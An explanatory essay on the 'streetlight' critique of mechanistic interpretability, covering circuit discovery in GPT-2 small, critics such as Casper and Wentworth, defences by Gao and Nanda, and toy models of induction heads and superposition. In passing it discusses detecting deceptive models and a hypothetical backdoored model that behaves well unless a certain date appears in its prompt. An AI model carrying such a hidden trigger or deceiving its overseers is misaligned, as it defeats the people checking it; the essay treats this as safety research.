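# The streetlight critique of mechanistic interpretability case studies

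## What a circuit case study is and how its subject gets chosen

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts that produce it. Developers design the training process, but they don't write the resulting computation, which is encoded in millions or billions of undocumented numbers. Researchers hope to understand those numbers well enough to predict what a model will do and to detect dangerous reasoning inside it. Much of their published work consists of case studies, which are papers or posts that each explain one behaviour of one or a few models in mechanistic detail.

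Proponents of the streetlight critique argue that researchers pick behaviours that are easy to explain, and that a run of successes on these is poor evidence about hard ones, including the ones that matter for safety. The name comes from an old joke about a drunk who looks for his house key under a street lamp, rather than where he dropped it, because the light is better there. The philosopher Abraham Kaplan brought the joke into the methodology of science in *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), where he called the habit "the principle of the drunkard's search" and complained that it spoiled a good deal of work in the behavioural sciences.

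### What is inside a transformer

A language model such as GPT-2 is a transformer, a type of network that reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At every token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads from that list and adds its output to it.

Attention heads and MLP layers do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for each position up to the current one and copies over a transformed version of the information at the positions with large weights. Researchers say that the head "attends" to those positions. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer transforms the numbers at one position at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says roughly that attention routes information, while MLPs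 reshape it and often retrieve facts. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

The network's components all add their outputs to the same running total, so a researcher can ask how much any one component contributed. This makes it reasonable to look for a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that someone claims produces one behaviour.

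The basic tool for testing such a claim is ablation, which removes or overwrites a component's activity to see how the model's behaviour changes. The simplest version sets the component's output to zero. But zero is arbitrary, and later parts of the network may rely on the component's usual output as a kind of constant, so many researchers substitute the component's average output instead. Activation patching substitutes the activity that the same component had on a different input. For example, a researcher might run the model on a sentence about Mary and John, run it again with other names, and copy one head's activity from the second run into the first. The component's effect is the model's score on the normal run minus its score on the patched run. If the score drops sharply, the component carried information the behaviour depends on. Path patching does the same to a single connection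 between components.

### The five steps, on one example

The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) divides circuit discovery into five steps. The best-known example is the indirect object identification circuit, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022).

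The first step is to define a task and a set of inputs on which the model performs it. Here the task is to finish a sentence in which one person gives something to another, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the wrong answer is "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, filled with random names from a list of 100 English first names and with places and objects from a short handmade list. Every filler word was one token long. Their score was the logit difference, which is the logit for the right name minus the logit for the wrong one. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and it ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

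Next the researcher divides the network into parts. Wang and colleagues used attention heads and left the MLP layers alone in all their main experiments. In a side test, they found that the model could still do the task after losing almost any single MLP layer, but not after losing every MLP layer beyond the first. So the circuit explains the attention heads' role in the task and leaves the MLPs' role unexplained.

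Step three is to find the relevant subgraph, the handful of parts that matter for this task. Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. For each head, they used path patching to swap in its activity from a matching sentence with three unrelated names, which destroys the information about who is giving and who is receiving. Three late heads pushed the answer strongly towards "Mary". They then traced which heads fed those three, and which heads fed those in turn, until they had 26 heads in seven groups.

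In step four, the researcher guesses what each part does and tests the guess. Sharkey and colleagues describe this as the least formulaic part of the procedure, in which the researcher forms a hypothesis, designs a custom experiment to test it, and repeats the process until satisfied. For the three late heads, the hypothesis was that they copy whichever name they attend to. To test it, Wang and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name, and checked whether that name was among the top five predictions. For these heads it was more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called them name mover heads.

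In the main part of the circuit, duplicate token heads, active at the second "John", detect that the name has already occurred. Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) carry that signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers' attention away from "John". The name movers then copy the remaining name. In effect, the circuit lists the names, drops the one that appears twice, and outputs the other.

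The remaining groups are messier. Induction heads and previous token heads detect the repeated name less directly. Two negative name mover heads push against the right answer, which Wang and colleagues speculate may be a hedge against confident mistakes. When they knocked out all three name movers at once, they expected the behaviour to break, but the logit difference fell by just 5%. Other heads, which had done little of this work before, took over the copying, and they added eight of these backup name movers to the circuit.

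The fifth step is to validate the whole circuit, commonly against three criteria. One is faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit on its own reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task. To measure it, Wang and colleagues replaced the activity of every head outside the circuit with that head's average on the sentences with three unrelated names, then compared average logit differences. The circuit's average differed from the full model's 3.56 by 0.46, or 13%, so they report that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, but they cite nothing for the range, and variance is a different measure.

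A high faithfulness score is easier to get than it sounds. Wang and colleagues also tried a naive circuit with about half as many heads as the one they proposed, leaving out the backup and negative name movers. Its average came within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the proposed circuit's, even though it omitted heads they had shown to matter.

This is why Wang and colleagues added a test of completeness, meaning whether the circuit includes everything it should. They removed the same set of heads from both the circuit and the full model, then checked whether performance fell equally in both. When they chose the heads at random, or removed one whole group at a time, the two scores stayed close. When they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some that made the scores differ by as much as 3.09, compared with an original score of 3.56. They also tested minimality, meaning whether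 the circuit contains only heads it needs. Every head passed, in the sense that removing it changed the score by at least 1% of the original once suitable other heads were also removed. The best-known circuit in the field therefore does well on average performance but fails the hardest test Wang and colleagues set for it, as they acknowledge.

### Where selection enters

At four points in this procedure somebody makes a choice that could tilt the outcome.

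Researchers first choose a model. Sharkey and colleagues list what an ideal shared test subject would offer: open code and training data, low cost, several copies trained from different random starting points, and enough resemblance to other systems that findings carry over. They say the models researchers have mostly used, including GPT-2, meet only some of these conditions. Size is an obvious worry, since GPT-2 small was already orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models of 2022. When Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, they again found a small set of heads that directly affect the output. But some of those heads did not attend to the two names at all, which suggested something more complicated than name movers. A team that started with the medium model might have had a less tidy explanation to publish.

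Researchers also choose which behaviour to study. Wang and colleagues say they chose their task because it is linguistically meaningful and "admits an interpretable algorithm". Taken at face value, this means they picked it partly because an explanation of the kind they wanted was likely to exist. The practice has continued. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies models trained so that most of their connections are zero, and reports circuits interpreted by hand for three tasks "chosen for their apparent simplicity". Sharkey and colleagues discuss the problem under the heading "Streetlight Interpretability".

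A behaviour that has worked once also tends to get picked again. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returns to indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, three and a half years on, because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways and there is an existing literature to compare with. These are sensible reasons, and they are also reasons that a behaviour nobody has studied could never satisfy in full. The circuit has become textbook material to the point that GPT-5, in a response printed in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), lists its main groups of heads, while crediting the work to Anthropic. (It came from Redwood Research and UC Berkeley.)

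The third choice, of prompts and metric, is less visible but has a surprisingly large effect on the result. GPT-2 small ranks "Mary" above "John" 99.3% of the time, but on the same sentences it gives "Mary" an average probability of only 49%. The logit difference ignores all the other words the model might have predicted. The ablation doesn't test how the model predicts that a name comes next, because the averages that Wang and colleagues substituted into the heads outside the circuit still contain that information. The 87% therefore measures only how well the circuit picks between two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model on the task. Different prompts or a stricter scoring rule could explain the gap from 99.3%, but either way, whether GPT-2 small can do the task depends on how someone chooses to score it.

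The prompts matter just as much. None of the 15 templates mentions the indirect object a second time before the blank. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that does ("Mary had a good day"), the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%, and the S-inhibition heads began attending to a position that the original analysis does not cover. Averaging can also hide variety within the chosen set. Faithfulness here compares two averages, so a circuit that is too confident on some sentences and not confident enough on others can still look accurate. Sharkey and colleagues cite later tests in which circuits matched the average well but individual examples badly. One possible explanation, from *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), is that the model can use different mechanisms for examples that a person groups under one task, and the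 usual methods may merge those mechanisms into a single circuit.

Finally, researchers choose which results to show. Sharkey and colleagues observe that papers rarely make the loop of guessing and testing explicit, because "only the final description is presented". A reader of a typical case study can't tell how many hypotheses the team rejected or how many tasks it tried and dropped. Wang and colleagues disclose more about their own circuit, including the completeness failure, the naive circuit that beat theirs on faithfulness, and a list of checks they ran out of time for.

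People often confuse streetlight selection with cherry-picking. Streetlight selection means choosing what to study because it is easy to study, regardless of whether the answer is there. It happens when researchers choose the model and behaviour, before they have any results, and they can do it honestly and say so in the introduction. Cherry-picking means showing the best results and leaving out the typical or failed ones. It happens after the results are in, and it misleads readers even about the case studied. The choice of prompts and metric can be either, depending on whether the team fixed them in advance or adjusted them after seeing which ones gave a clean picture. Publishing every failed experiment would fix cherry-picking but not streetlight selection, because even a complete set of results on the Mary and John prompts would tell readers only about that task.

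## The argument that interpretability studies what is easy

Critics of circuit research mostly accept that a published circuit can be right about the behaviour it describes. They object to what people conclude from a collection of such circuits, or to the amount of work that went into it. Their complaint is really four claims:

1. The evidence claim: selected cases make the methods look more successful than they are in general.
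2. The relevance claim: the behaviours researchers study are not the ones that matter for safety.
3. The method-selection claim: judging methods on easy cases favours methods that fail on hard ones.
4. The allocation claim: too much research effort goes to easy cases.

One can accept any of these claims without accepting the others. For example, researchers could report their failures scrupulously, so that nobody overrates their methods, and still spend far too much time on easy tasks such as completing sentences about Mary and John.

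Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at MIT, makes all four claims in his blog series *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023). Sharkey and colleagues mostly make the claims about evidence and method selection. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that most AI safety work goes to easy problems that don't matter much, which combines the claims about relevance and allocation. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, 2023) and *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) make those two claims about interpretability in particular, and also criticize cherry-picking.

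### Casper's four criticisms

Casper takes an engineer's view of interpretability and judges an interpretation by how useful it is. A useful interpretation might let someone predict how a model will handle new inputs, edit the model in a controlled way, or replace it with a simpler program. He criticizes circuit-style papers by AI safety researchers, including the one by Wang and colleagues, and thinks each has at least one of four faults: cherry-picking, toy tasks, dependence on human effort, and failure to produce competitive tools.

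He accepts the use of a few attractive examples to build intuition, and admits that he puts his own most flattering results in Figure 1. He objects when a paper's whole argument is a series of good examples. His main example is work on image models by Chris Olah and colleagues, who picked out groups of neurons whose connections seemed to make sense and presented them as circuits, without correcting for how many other groups they could have picked.

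To see why the correction matters, suppose a researcher inspects 100 groups of neurons that do nothing coherent, and each has a 5% chance of looking coherent anyway. About five will look like circuits, and the chance that at least one does is over 99%. A paper that showed only those five would look convincing, even though none of them is a real circuit.

Even a circuit that performs a task in isolation may not be the one the full network uses. Casper cites Ramanujan and colleagues, who showed in 2020 that you can "train" a network just by deleting the parameters that don't help with a task. Pruning a network to its useful parts may therefore create a circuit rather than uncover an existing one. Wang and colleagues partly guarded against this by also knocking heads out of the full model.

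Casper says that none of the toy tasks in these papers seems uniquely compelling for AI safety, and that the papers don't explain how the researchers chose them. He suspects that some of the results "could have been effectively p-hacked", meaning that researchers may have tried one task after another until something worked. He doesn't show that anyone did this. He suspects it because the explanations are missing, and he wants researchers to supply them. He is a little unfair to Wang and colleagues, who did give a reason for their choice. But part of their reason was that the task can be solved by an interpretable algorithm, which does little to rebut him.

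His main argument against toy tasks is that people use neural networks for problems nobody knows how to solve with an ordinary program, whereas a person could easily guess the mechanisms in the case studies he examines. Someone who can guess the mechanism could also write the program, and a practical problem like that "is not a deep learning problem". So he expects failures in advanced, high-stakes systems to come from mechanisms that are much harder to guess, and he thinks research on toy tasks leaves a fundamental gap between what the field does and what is needed for safety. In a 2018 interview that Hendrycks and Hiscott quote, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton similarly said that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved that problem ages ago.

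I'd be wary of one step here, which is the move from the task to the model.

A few lines of code could finish Wang and colleagues' sentences by finding the name that appears only once. GPT-2 small contains this simple mechanism, even though nobody could write the whole model that way. A dangerous behaviour in a complicated model might also have a simple mechanism. For example, a model could behave well unless a certain date appears in the prompt. Casper replies that hidden misalignment will probably involve a substantial amount of internal circuitry as well as a trigger that is hard to find. The argument depends on this guess about future systems.

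The claim that researchers mostly find mechanisms they can guess has better support. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) reports that, as far as its authors knew, every circuit identified in a real-world language model had required researchers to specify the full algorithm beforehand. Such a search can only confirm an algorithm that someone has already thought of. This description is too strong for the Mary and John study, where the backup name movers surprised Wang and colleagues. Still, they knew the right answer and could easily imagine a procedure for reaching it.

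Casper's complaint about human effort follows from this. He thinks the hard part of mechanistic interpretability is coming up with good hypotheses about what a network computes, which he compares to writing a program from examples or translating between programming languages. Researchers who choose tasks where a person can supply the hypothesis avoid the hard part. He says automating hypothesis generation is the only kind of mechanistic work that AI safety researchers should prioritise.

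Interpretability still takes noticeable labour on tasks that researchers choose for their simplicity. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* reports roughly a researcher-day of work for each circuit interpreted by hand, in models trained to make this easier. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe how DeepMind worked for months to explain one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and produced only a partial explanation.

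Automation alone doesn't remove the selection problem. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) presents an algorithm that searches for the relevant subgraph, but a person still picks the behaviour, and the paper recommends a clearly defined one because its circuit will be easier to interpret. The team tested the algorithm on six tasks. Researchers had already analysed four of them, and the other two used tiny transformers compiled from known algorithms. Grading the search requires a known answer, so the tests only measure how well it recovers circuits that people had already managed to find or build.

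Finally, Casper says that mechanistic interpretability has failed to produce tools that engineers would choose over the alternatives. He wrote in early 2023 that the field had yielded few useful techniques for diagnosing, debugging or editing models. He suggests that this may explain the shortage of realistic case studies, because researchers may avoid practical problems on which their methods can't compete. That is possible, but the shortage alone can't establish it, because there would be the same shortage if researchers had never tried such problems. In response, Casper proposed tests on problems that the researchers hadn't picked, including planted trojans.

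Some practitioners have since begun asking his question. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, writes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks trained to express a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. The team spent the first half of the year trying to improve some "pretty mediocre metrics", and Nanda doesn't think he learned much until he began asking whether the technique was useful.

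Casper concedes that all the works he discusses "provide fairly compelling cases for their mechanistic hypotheses", and that a couple of them leave little room for plausible doubt. He praises Wang and colleagues for their ablation tests. He also wants exploratory work and toy models to continue, as long as researchers are honest that the work is exploratory and can explain how it might lead to something practical. In a podcast interview with Daniel Filan in May 2023, he asked for a mix of basic science and engineering, but said he was arguing for more engineering because most safety-motivated interpretability aimed at basic understanding. He added that practical tests show progress more clearly, and that people had been making the same case for basic science since about 2017 without any particularly remarkable progress, though he acknowledged that this last claim was very general.

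These concessions matter for the evidence claim. If the published explanations are mostly sound, then the problem lies in generalising from them.

### What selection does to a success rate

Sharkey and colleagues, who include Casper, Nanda, and researchers from Anthropic and Apollo Research, also raise this complaint in their review of the field's problems. Their paragraph on "Streetlight Interpretability", at the end of their discussion of circuit discovery, is much narrower than Casper's posts. They warn that if researchers choose tasks because they suit the procedure, success on those tasks may not carry over to others. Elsewhere they discuss a bias towards methods that perform well in the best case, and the field's reliance on toy models. Not every author necessarily endorses every sentence, but the review suggests that critics and practitioners agree that the problem exists and disagree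 more about its size.

Nobody knows how large this effect is, because nobody has a complete list of a model's behaviours to sample from. Invented numbers can still show how it works. Suppose researchers might want to explain 200 behaviours, of which 20 are easy and 180 are hard, and a method explains 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones.

Suppose a model has 200 behaviours, of which 20 are easy to explain and 180 are hard. A team that studies only the easy ones explains 18 of them and reports a success rate of 90%. If it studied all 200, it would explain those 18 and another 18 hard ones, for a success rate of 18%. The reported rate is correct for easy behaviours but five times too high for behaviours in general, even though the team hid nothing and made no mistakes.

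With the same numbers, cherry-picking distorts the published record in a different way. Suppose researchers try all 200 behaviours and publish only their successes. Readers will see 36 successful case studies, half of them on easy behaviours, even though easy behaviours make up only a tenth of the total. These researchers could correct the record by publishing their 164 failures, whereas the team that studied only easy behaviours has just two failures to publish.

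The arithmetic assumes that ease of study predicts success. If researchers were bad at telling which behaviours are easy, and the method explained 18% of both the supposedly easy ones and the rest, then studying only the first group would give the right answer. The arithmetic also treats explanation as all or nothing, whereas the circuit for Mary and John passes some tests and fails others. Finally, it counts every behaviour equally. Someone who cares only about safety would need the success rate for dangerous behaviours. If those are all hard, that rate is 10%, which is lower than the average.

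The method-selection claim needs a second method. Keep the same 200 invented behaviours, and suppose that method A is very good on easy ones and nearly useless on hard ones, while method B is decent on both:

| | 20 easy behaviours | 180 hard behaviours | All 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 19 explained (95%) | 9 explained (5%) | 28 explained (14%) |
| Method B | 14 explained (70%) | 72 explained (40%) | 86 explained (43%) |

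A explains 25 percentage points more of the easy behaviours than B does, so anyone who compares the two only on those will prefer A. Over the full set, B explains about three times as many behaviours as A. A is the better choice only if easy behaviours make up more than about 58% of the ones you care about.

This seems worse to me than an inflated success rate.

A reader who knows how a team picked its cases can discount the 90%, but can't recover method B if researchers dropped it years ago because it lost to A. Casper describes the same process using Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim for it. If researchers judge explanations by how convincing they look, they will get better at explaining simple mechanisms that people easily understand. If they show each other their best cases, they will develop methods that work well in the best case,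 but safety requires methods that work well in the average or worst case.

*Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, makes a parallel argument about explanation methods in general. It compares them to clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups. To get mathematical guarantees for these algorithms, researchers had to make assumptions so strong that the groups would have been obvious to anyone who looked at the data. The post argues that explanation methods, likewise, can be shown to work only in simple settings where there is little need for an explanation.

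The table does not show that real methods trade off easy behaviours against hard ones as A and B do. A method that wins on easy behaviours might also win on hard ones, in which case easy tests would be a reliable, low-effort way to compare methods. The table also treats the success rates as fixed. Suppose that work on the 20 easy behaviours in the first example taught researchers enough to raise the hard rate from 10% to 30%. The method would then explain 54 hard behaviours as well as the 18 easy ones, and its overall rate would double from 18% to 36%. Starting with easy behaviours would then have been a good choice, but the arithmetic doesn't show whether such learning happens.

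### Why a field drifts towards easy problems

Wentworth offers two explanations for why intelligent people would keep doing this kind of selection if it is so harmful. He applies both to AI alignment as a whole.

His main explanation doesn't require anyone to prefer easy problems. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people can't check. After a few months she realises that she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob works on debate, a scheme in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge the answer. He gets some small but tangible results, so he carries on and his funders keep paying him. They can easily see that he is making progress on something, but they can hardly measure whether it helps anyone survive advanced AI.

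This could affect interpretability quickly. Suppose 50 researchers start on easy behaviours and 50 on hard ones, with the invented success rates from earlier of 90% and 10%. If everyone without a result leaves or changes topic, 45 of the first group and 5 of the second remain. Easy behaviours then occupy 90% of the field, even though nobody switched to them to make their work easier.

Wentworth's other explanation is psychological. His third character, Carol, reaches the core of a hard problem, sees no way to begin, and "reflexively flinches away" to something easier. She then justifies the switch, for instance by calling the easier version a useful step towards the full problem. Hendrycks and Hiscott also suggest that mechanistic interpretability attracts mathematically inclined people who like neat explanations, whether or not neural networks have them.

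Theories like Carol's are hard to test, because a researcher who flinched from a hard problem and one who sensibly chose a manageable one will explain their choice in the same way. Wentworth acknowledges that he is speculating about other people's minds and apologises for being unfair. He also assumes that most of the field is streetlighting, and refers readers elsewhere for the argument. His post can therefore explain a drift towards easy problems, if there is one, but it is not independent evidence that the drift has done harm. He grants that under his selection model "it's totally possible that the easy things are the right things to focus on". One reviewer of the post thinks they often are, and calls much of what Wentworth criticises "correct prioritization by tractability". Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, points out that many fields progress through a few good people despite bad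 incentives.

### Whether the easy behaviours matter for safety

Segerie is more interested in what a success would be good for than in the success rate. He says researchers studied induction heads, the attention heads that help a model continue a repeated pattern, because they were easy to study. He gives the Mary and John circuit as another example and says it isn't at all clear how reverse-engineering it would help anyone detect deception.

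Segerie is replying to Nanda's idea that researchers might catch a deceptive model by looking at random bits of it and identifying the circuits there. He calls the Mary and John circuit "a random circuit", by which he seems to mean an arbitrary one, but it was not randomly sampled. Selection is a particular problem for Nanda's idea because random inspection works only if researchers can explain whatever part they land on, and their success with parts they chose for being explicable gives little assurance that they can.

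Segerie also doubts that even a complete catalogue of circuits would be enough to detect deception, because a system might deceive people through the interaction of many parts, none of which looks dangerous alone. If he is right, studying hard behaviours instead of easy ones would help less than the streetlight critique implies.

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that a model's complexity exists largely to handle edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer. They argue that an explanation short enough for a person to grasp has to leave out many of these cases, which are often where the risks arise. The relevance claim therefore also applies to which cases of a single behaviour an explanation covers. For example, Wang and colleagues' account of the Mary and John circuit does not cover what the model does when the prompt mentions Mary a second time.

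Hendrycks and Hiscott also contrast a multi-terabyte model with a one-paragraph explanation. The contrast is a reason to doubt that an entire model can be summarised. It has less force against a case study, which tries to explain only one behaviour and could do so briefly without compressing the rest of the model. Hendrycks also promotes an alternative, representation engineering, which studies and adjusts patterns of activity across many neurons at once. That doesn't make the edge-case argument wrong, but it is relevant to his recommendation to move resources away from circuits.

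The critics disagree about how to reallocate research effort. Casper wants interpretability researchers to work less on toy problems and more on practical ones. Segerie, like Hendrycks and Hiscott, wants less mechanistic interpretability relative to other research. That would be reasonable only if mechanistic interpretability had failings beyond its choice of examples. Wentworth would recruit people with roughly the skills of a physics postdoc to work on the hard problems, in a community mostly separate from the existing one.

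Only Segerie gives counts. At the end of a 2023 session of ARENA, a training programme for AI safety researchers, 14 of 16 final projects were on interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew 3.12 times as many participants as its other technical hackathons. These figures show what beginners choose to work on, and a final project on a training course is partly an exercise. Segerie says he is less confident that senior researchers are overrepresented in interpretability. He also counts all interpretability work together, so his figures don't show how much of it is on easy cases.

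## The reply that easy cases are the right place to start

Most defenders of case studies concede that researchers pick easy behaviours, and argue that they are right to do so. The defence is scattered across posts, papers and comment threads, but it comes down to this:

1. Small cases are cheap to repeat, often have a known answer, and let a researcher isolate one difficulty at a time.
2. Once a method works on small cases, researchers can try it on larger ones, then keep it or drop it depending on whether it scales.
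3. Other sciences advanced by studying convenient organisms before important ones.
4. So interpretability researchers should begin with easy cases, even ones that nobody cares about for their own sake.

Few critics would dispute the first premise. If a technique gives the wrong explanation of a network whose mechanism researchers already know, the technique is at fault. If it gives a strange explanation of a large language model, it's hard to tell whether the technique is wrong or the model is strange.

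The second premise matters most, because it is the answer to the method-selection claim. In the invented example from the previous section, method A beats method B on easy behaviours and loses badly on hard ones. Choosing A does little harm if someone soon tries it on hard behaviours, sees it fail and goes back to B, but a lot of harm if its users stay with it because they keep getting results, as we would expect from Wentworth's story of Alice and Bob.

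The third premise is an analogy with model organisms. Early geneticists studied fruit flies, which breed quickly and are easy to keep, and much of what they learned about chromosomes also held for people because flies and people inherited a lot of cell machinery from a common ancestor. Neural networks have no common ancestor, though they often share an architecture, a training method and a great deal of training text. So the analogy needs some version of universality, the hypothesis that different networks trained on similar problems end up with similar mechanisms. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* calls it plausible that the same circuit motifs appear in models of different sizes, but this has to be tested empirically.

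In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who works on interpretability, also compares the field with biology. Potts points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up. This is a better argument for ambitious research than for studying toy tasks. Potts wants researchers to analyse problems that matter, not only toy problems that illustrate a method in the hope that someone else will use it for something important.

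### What defenders told the critics

Neel Nanda has made a practical case for studying algorithmic tasks, such as sorting a short list or adding two numbers. He calls this interpretability on easy mode, because the model does only one job, the researcher knows the best solution, and the network is tiny. Nanda recommends such tasks mainly for investigating a confusing phenomenon in larger models. The researcher finds the smallest setting in which the phenomenon still occurs, reverse-engineers the model there, works out which lessons should generalise, and checks them in other models.

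Without that last step, the researcher has only explained a toy model. Nanda also suggests working in the opposite direction, by training a tiny model on a simplified version of the Mary and John task and checking whether it learns the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. He makes a similar case for toy language models, which are small transformers trained on ordinary text. Because they have to process language, they have a better chance of resembling larger models. He said, however, that he was less excited about algorithmic tasks than about several other kinds of interpretability research.

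One reader made the more general objection to Casper that science has a huge number of cases in which toy problems led to theories that helped with real ones, and that a deep understanding of small mechanisms can be useful in ways that are hard to predict. Casper found this plausible but hand-wavy. He doubted that the benefits would favour safety in particular, and said that toy work had not yet produced competitive tools.

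A commenter on Segerie's post thought that asking for a theory of impact was the wrong way to judge new science, because nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it, and Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical value. Another said that watchmakers, gunsmiths and opticians cared nothing for astronomy, but their crafts eventually made space telescopes possible. Segerie answered that anyone could make the electricity argument for any research programme. He is right, because the argument supports funding some research without an obvious use but gives no reason to choose research on circuits.

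Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, made a better version of the argument in his exchange with Wentworth. He agreed that a lot of alignment work is streetlighting, but he thought Wentworth was missing the progress in it by comparing it with an ideal solution. His example was the long argument over whether neural networks could lead to general intelligence. Linguists and computer vision researchers used to complain that the networks only matched surface patterns and made no progress on real understanding. The complaint was reasonable, because the networks were shallow in many ways, but scaling them up turned out to be big progress. So work that advances a hard problem often doesn't look like work on that problem. Gao added that at least 90% of the papers at a big machine learning conference contribute nothing to general AI, while the field still moves alarmingly fast.

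Wentworth accepted that a field can make progress even if most of its work is bad, but he worried that in alignment the bad work is also the work that spreads. He proposed judging whether a piece of research is a real step by asking whether it will still be relevant once the rest of the problem is solved, when several other things will have changed in ways nobody can predict yet. Gao replied that interpretability might pass this test. He said that at the time of GPT-2, nobody could tell whether a program that wrote amusing fake articles was a first step towards general intelligence or a curiosity, and that interpretability is in a similar position now.

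Wentworth, the best-known streetlight critic in AI safety, largely agreed at this point and partly exempted mechanistic interpretability from his critique. He said interpretability is much closer to what he imagines a field without streetlighting would look like. He still thought about 90% of it was bad, usually because of streetlighting, but he didn't think the bad work was crowding out the good. He expected the field to run out of time, but he would call it plausibly on track to handle the core problems of alignment if humanity had ten times as much time as he expected.

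Gao chose neural networks as his example because everyone now knows they worked, but many other AI programmes that looked shallow to their critics really were shallow. The whole defence has this weakness of arguing from a known success.

In December 2025 Gao published a longer defence, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Others were moving to more immediately useful work at the time, as in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Gao wants to understand networks completely, which he compares to using a proper debugger instead of adding print statements throughout a program and guessing from the output. Future systems will probably differ a lot from current ones, so he also wants to know why a safety technique works, which might give some warning before it stops working.

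He responds to the charge that the results are easy by arguing that researchers can keep raising the standard. Every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest tests of an explanation that researchers can think of, so there is still plenty of room for improvement. He imagines researchers learning from a fully interpretable GPT-1 how to build an interpretable GPT-2, and so on to larger models. On this view, small models are worth studying even if the method used on them can never be applied to the largest ones.

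One reader of Gao's post doubted that anyone could climb this ladder, because answering an arbitrary question about a model with confidence requires ruling out hidden structure anywhere in it that would invalidate the answer. The reader mentioned two practical obstacles, negative heads and self-repair, in which other parts of the model take over from missing ones. The Mary and John circuit has both. Another, more sympathetic reader thought a promising agenda should mean one that could produce useful results after ten years of effort, even if its results look very limited now.

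These arguments depend on whether small cases have in fact led to larger ones. Three examples come up again and again.

### Induction heads

Suppose a document mentions "Ada Quill" and later says "Ada" again. An induction head helps the model predict "Quill".

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how a two-layer transformer that has seen "Ada Quill" predicts "Quill" after a second "Ada". In the first layer, a previous token head records at the position of "Quill" that the preceding token was "Ada". In the second layer, an induction head at the second "Ada" searches for a position with that record, finds "Quill", and copies it into the prediction. The mechanism needs two layers because the second head uses the first head's output. A researcher can trace every step in a model this small.

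The same kinds of heads then turned up in larger models, including GPT-2 small, where both belong to the Mary and John circuit. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found induction heads in a range of models, the largest with billions of parameters, and argued that these heads might account for much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. But their evidence was weaker for larger models, where they relied mostly on correlations, than for small models without MLP layers, where they could intervene on the heads and observe the effect.

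According to Potts, the discovery of induction heads also led to better state space models, a family of networks that compete with transformers. He names H3 and BASED as examples. This at least partly answers Casper's complaint that nothing practical comes of toy work, though the benefit was to capabilities rather than safety.

People disagree about how much the behaviour matters. Segerie joked that researchers might be on track to reverse-engineer regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. A commenter replied that continuing a pattern of the form "A is followed by B, here is A again" resembles a basic rule of logic, and that finding this inside a network is evidence that language models do something like reasoning. The mechanism has the same structure on either reading, so its structure doesn't settle the disagreement.

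### From superposition to sparse autoencoders

The next example began with the puzzle of why, in many networks, a single neuron responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to say what the neuron does. Researchers at Anthropic suspected superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the features overlap. To study this, they built tiny networks that compress a long list of features into fewer dimensions and are trained to reconstruct the list. Nanda considers this an excellent toy model because it keeps the property that causes the puzzle and discards nearly everything else.

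A small calculation shows how superposition can fit five features into a two-dimensional plane, which seems to have room for only two. Each feature is an arrow, and the five arrows are spaced 72 degrees apart. The reading for a feature is how far the current point lies along its arrow. If only feature 1 is active, the five readings are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. A simple network can subtract 0.31 from each reading and set anything negative to zero, which leaves only feature 1.

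But if features 1 and 3 are active together, each reads 0.19, while feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, reads 0.62. The network would then report the wrong feature. The scheme is therefore useful only if few features are active at once.

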